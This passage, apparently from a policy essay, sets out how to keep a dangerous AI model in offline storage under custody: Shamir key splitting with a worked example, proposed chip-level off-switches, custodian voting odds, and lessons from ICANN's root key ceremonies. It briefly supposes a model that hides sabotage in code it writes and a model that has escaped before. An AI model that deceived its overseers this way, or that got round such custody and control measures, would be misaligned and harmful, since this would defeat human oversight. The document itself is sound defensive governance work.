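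The model finds the flaw after nine hours and proposes a repair. The engineers confirm the flaw themselves but write their own repair, because they can be surer of forty lines they wrote than of forty lines from a model that may hide something in them. Hospitals begin installing it the next morning. The review took six hours, during which more patients had their operations postponed, and the file records this as a harm caused by the decision.

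The ministry then asks the developer to leave the model running in case the attackers return. The approval covered only one flaw and 48 hours, so staff wipe the working copy and return the drive to storage. If there is another attack, the ministry will have to submit a new file.

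## How can custody of the stored model prevent a hasty restart?

A manager who has both the drive and the password can skip the restart file and run the model immediately. Developers can prevent this by dividing what a restart needs among several custodians and requiring a waiting period before any restart.

No developer is publicly known to guard a dangerous frontier model in this way, so the evidence comes from cryptography, a proposed design for AI chips, and the records of a secret key that protects the internet's address system.

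### Separating the drive from the key

Many people usually have access to a model's weights while it is in development. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes this to the number of teams that work on training, and describes a dedicated team that continuously checks who has access and how they use it. Moving the weights to offline storage lets the developer cut the number of people with access to a handful. The developer encrypts the weights, puts the drive in one building and keeps the key in another, so that a thief, or an executive impatient to restart the model, has to get into both buildings.

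Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with the drive or the key. Staff can also put the drive in a tamper-evident bag, which nobody can open without visibly damaging it. Auditors can then compare the bag's serial number with the custody record. The bag makes a restart much harder to hide, though it doesn't prevent one.

A time lock on the safe can enforce a delay, because it opens only a set number of hours after somebody enters the combination. Choosing custodians who live a flight away also adds a delay, because they need time to travel. The delay should start when every custodian and reviewer has received the restart request, so that anyone who objects has time to say so.

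### Splitting the key

If one person holds the key, they may lose it, die or take a bribe. Giving copies to five people makes loss less likely but theft easier, because a thief needs only one copy.

Ordinary locks are a poor way to make a restart require several people. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, repeats a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, one for every group of five, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

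Shamir's own method needs only one number per person. Suppose the secret key is 8, and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. Whoever splits the key picks two more numbers at random, say 2 and 1, and uses them to write a formula:

q(x) = 8 + 2x + x²

Custodian 1 gets the value at x = 1, custodian 2 the value at x = 2, and so on. Each value is the remainder after division by 13, a prime number larger than both the key and the number of custodians.

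| Custodian | 8 + 2x + x² | Part (remainder after dividing by 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 23 | 10 |
| 4 | 32 | 6 |
| 5 | 43 | 4 |

The key is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so any three custodians can work it out. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is:

(3 × 11) − (3 × 3) + 10 = 34, which leaves a remainder of 8.

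Without the third part, custodians 1 and 2 know only that the sum is 24 plus some number from 0 to 12. Each possible number gives a different key, so they know no more about the key than an outsider does. Real keys are far longer, but the method is the same.

Each part of a split secret is as long as the secret itself, so custodians should split the short key rather than the terabytes of weights. They can also replace the parts without changing the key, by choosing a new formula that starts with the same number. Old parts don't combine with new ones, which helps if a thief has been collecting them one at a time. Shamir suggests that a company president could hold three parts, but for a dangerous model this would be a mistake, because the president could then restart it alone.

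The key is vulnerable when three custodians combine their parts, because a device briefly holds the whole key and whoever controls the device could keep a copy. *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper on training models with encrypted data, uses a newer kind of scheme that lets a group decrypt something together without ever assembling the secret key. That would protect the key, but accelerators still need the decrypted weights to run the model, so somebody in the room could copy those. After each restart, the custodians should encrypt the weights under a fresh key and destroy the old encrypted copy.

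### Control of the chips

A person who has the drive and the key still needs a suitable server to run the model. Cloud providers can already refuse a customer, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the customer can go to a provider in a less regulated country, and that refusing service doesn't stop people who own suitable machines.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the control into the chips. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some simple function that the chip can't do without, such as addition. It would work as follows:

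1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so its function doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. Nobody can use the licence twice, because the block generates a new number each time.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Every operation uses up some of it, and at zero the function stops again.

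Nobody has to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a hidden chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about half a percent of the area of an Nvidia H100. He also wants several independent parties to hold the signing key together, so that a thief can't get it from any one of them.

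Chip licences could enforce the end of an approved run of a stored model. If the custodians approved 48 hours and everyone forgot about the model, the chips would stop by themselves. But a licence in the basic design covers any computation, so someone with chips licensed for ordinary work could load the dangerous model onto them. Petrie leaves licences for particular weights to future work. His main aim is to stop unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, whereas a model as large as Mistral Large 3 needs eight.

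The switches also don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such mechanisms as largely theoretical, and Petrie expects new chips to take years to design and longer to replace the old ones, which would still work without a licence. For now, a developer could get some of the benefit by keeping the only approved server in a sealed room and giving the key to a different institution.

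### Five custodians in an emergency

The number of custodians who must agree matters less than it seems. As an illustration, suppose that five custodians each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly agreeing to a restart, that they decide independently, and that three must agree. The chance that at least three wrongly agree is:

(10 × 0.2³ × 0.8²) + (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or about 6 percent.

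This is much safer than trusting one person. But in an emergency, all five custodians hear the same news and get calls from the same ministers, so each might have an 80 percent chance of agreeing to a restart. The same calculation then gives a 94 percent chance that the restart is approved, which is worse than relying on a single custodian, whether on a calm day or in the same emergency.

Requiring more custodians helps, but it makes the key easier to lose. The last column assumes that each part has a 5 percent chance of being lost:

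| Custodians who must agree | Wrong restart, calm (20 percent each) | Wrong restart, emergency (80 percent each) | Key survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 6 percent | 94 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7 percent | 74 percent | 98 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03 percent | 33 percent | 77 percent |

People sometimes lose their parts of a key. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its 2025 election because one of three trustees lost his key and the system needed all three, according to Schneier in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association then decided to require only two of the three in future, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

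Losing the key to a dangerous model amounts to destroying its weights, which is less of a disaster than losing the key to an election. A developer that would rather lose the model than see it misused can therefore require more custodians than most organisations would. But investigators may still need the weights, so it is better to decide deliberately whether they get them than to lose the weights by accident.

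Choosing custodians who face different pressures works better. Suppose three of five must still agree, but the emergency raises the chance of wrongly agreeing to 80 percent for only two of them, while the other three stay at 20 percent. The chance of a wrong restart is then about 35 percent, nearly as low as if all five were under pressure and all had to agree. The key still survives 99.9 percent of the time.

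No more than one or two parts should go to people who work for the developer or are fighting the attack. The others could go to a university in another country, a retired judge, or a safety institute with no role in defending networks. The holders should also get their information from more than one source, because the calculation is valid only if they judge independently, and five people who have all read the same mistaken briefing don't.

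### The internet's root key

The closest working example is the custody of the root key for DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that lets computers check that an answer from the domain name system is genuine. Trust in all the system's other keys depends on this one. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its IANA department and keeps it in tamper-resistant devices in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

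Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven outside officers must take part whenever staff activate the devices. A separate recovery key is split among seven holders, and five must combine their parts to use it. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their part. The officers' smartcards all have the same published PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from controlling access to the cards.

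The cards are in safe deposit boxes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) explains that each box needs two keys, one held by the officer and the other by a staff member called the ceremony administrator. The administrator may not enter the safe room alone.

About four times a year, staff and officers meet to use the key. They follow a published script and stream the event online, and anyone with a concern can interrupt. Davies (2020) explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace the key if it learns of a breach. A developer can't fix the theft of a model by replacing it, because the stolen weights keep working. Seals and cameras, which reveal a breach, are therefore less useful for a model than for the key, while locks, which help prevent one, are more useful.

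#### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff went to upgrade the lock on a safe and couldn't open it. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move. Davies, who runs IANA, reports that drilling took about 20 hours over two days and set off the lock's defences. The ceremony took place four days late.

IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) told users that service would continue without interruption, and that the Virginia site was available if the repair failed. The delay did little harm because the February ceremony produced signatures for April to June. An emergency restart would have no such time to spare, and keeping a model at a second site would create another copy that somebody could steal.

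The episode also suggests how much delay a good safe provides. People who were entitled to open it, working openly with a locksmith, got in after about 20 hours of work. A safe can therefore delay a determined developer or government, but it can't do much more. Drilling the safe won't defeat a split key if the custodians keep their parts somewhere else.

#### The pandemic ceremony

The next ceremony, due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020, needed outside officers who could no longer travel. If nobody held it, DNSSEC would stop working in July. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four options:

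- hold the ceremony as planned;
- use only officers based in the United States;
- use only staff near Los Angeles;
- suspend signing altogether, with a high risk of widespread outages.

An internal ICANN committee revised the rules on 6 April to allow these options, and the board approved the plan ten days later. ICANN chose the third option. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four ICANN employees, although three sets were enough to activate the key. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, seven people were to be on site, and the officers would take part remotely. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so ICANN didn't need the officers again until 2021.

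When the idea first came up, Myasoedov (2020) warned on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the system. ICANN had good answers to this objection. The emergency was real, the officers agreed to the plan and could watch and object, and ICANN published the recordings. No misuse of the key is known.

But for a time, ICANN's own rules let its employees hold everything they needed to use the key. Only rules, cameras and the employees' honesty stopped them from using it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still lets staff drill open the boxes while filming themselves if the officers can't come and time is running out.

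The pandemic also undermines the custodian calculation, which treated lost parts as independent accidents. In April 2020 it made nearly all the officers unavailable at the same time. Spreading custodians far apart makes them harder to corrupt together, but it also makes them harder to gather, and Davies calls the worldwide dispersal of roles "your worst enemy" in recovering from such a threat.

ICANN had to bypass its custodians because doing nothing would have broken part of the internet. If nobody can gather the custodians of a dangerous model, the model stays off. The custody rules therefore don't need an option for staff to act alone, and any change to the rules should apply only to requests made after a waiting period. Otherwise a developer could change the rules and bypass the custodians within a week, with much less justification than ICANN had.

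### How long to wait, and when to delete

A compulsory delay can cost lives. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a restart would save two lives an hour compared with the other tools available, so that a 24-hour wait costs 48 lives, and that losing control of the model would cost a million. The wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than:

48 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000048, or about 1 in 21,000.

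For a model that has escaped before, a day's delay could well achieve this, but only if the day is spent on competent checking. The rule should therefore state who checks what during the wait. It should also set a shorter delay, perhaps a few hours, for running the model in isolation than for connecting it to other people's systems.

A deletion date is a similar rule because it takes a decision away from people who will be under pressure when the date arrives. Under IANA's policy, a replaced root key expires after 30 days, and staff must destroy it at the next ceremony at each site. Nobody has to vote on destroying the key, whereas governments repeatedly had to agree on destroying the smallpox stocks.

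But the event that starts this process has been slow to arrive. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that ICANN planned to replace the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted this. The first replacement was in October 2018, and ICANN began using the next new key on 11 October 2026, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). A model's deletion should depend on a calendar date, and extending that date should require at least as many custodians as a restart.

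Splitting the key among custodians makes a deletion date easier to enforce. If three of five parts unlock the model, any three custodians can also delete it for good by destroying their parts, and the developer can't stop them. But three custodians could also destroy the evidence early, perhaps because a company under investigation had asked them to.

### When custodians have no choice

A court can order custodians to hand over their parts of the key, a government can pass a law that replaces them, and a criminal can threaten their families. If three of five custodians must agree and no country has more than two, no single government can compel enough of them. But governments may not accept this arrangement. The June 2026 directive barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and officials could object as strongly to foreigners holding part of a model's key.

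A split key gives some protection against a change of management, which a written rule alone does not. A new chief executive can replace the custodians with friends, but the friends can't get working parts of the key unless enough of the old custodians help to issue them. Custodians will mostly obey a lawful order to restart the model, and probably should. But custody can make the order public and delay the restart long enough for somebody to challenge it, a considerable advantage over a system where a phone call to one engineer is enough.

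None of this helps if another copy exists, whether forgotten or stolen. Of the measures described here, only Petrie's switches could stop a copy that nobody knows about, and only if it were running on chips that had them. Custodians should therefore ask to see the results of the developer's search for copies before they accept their parts.
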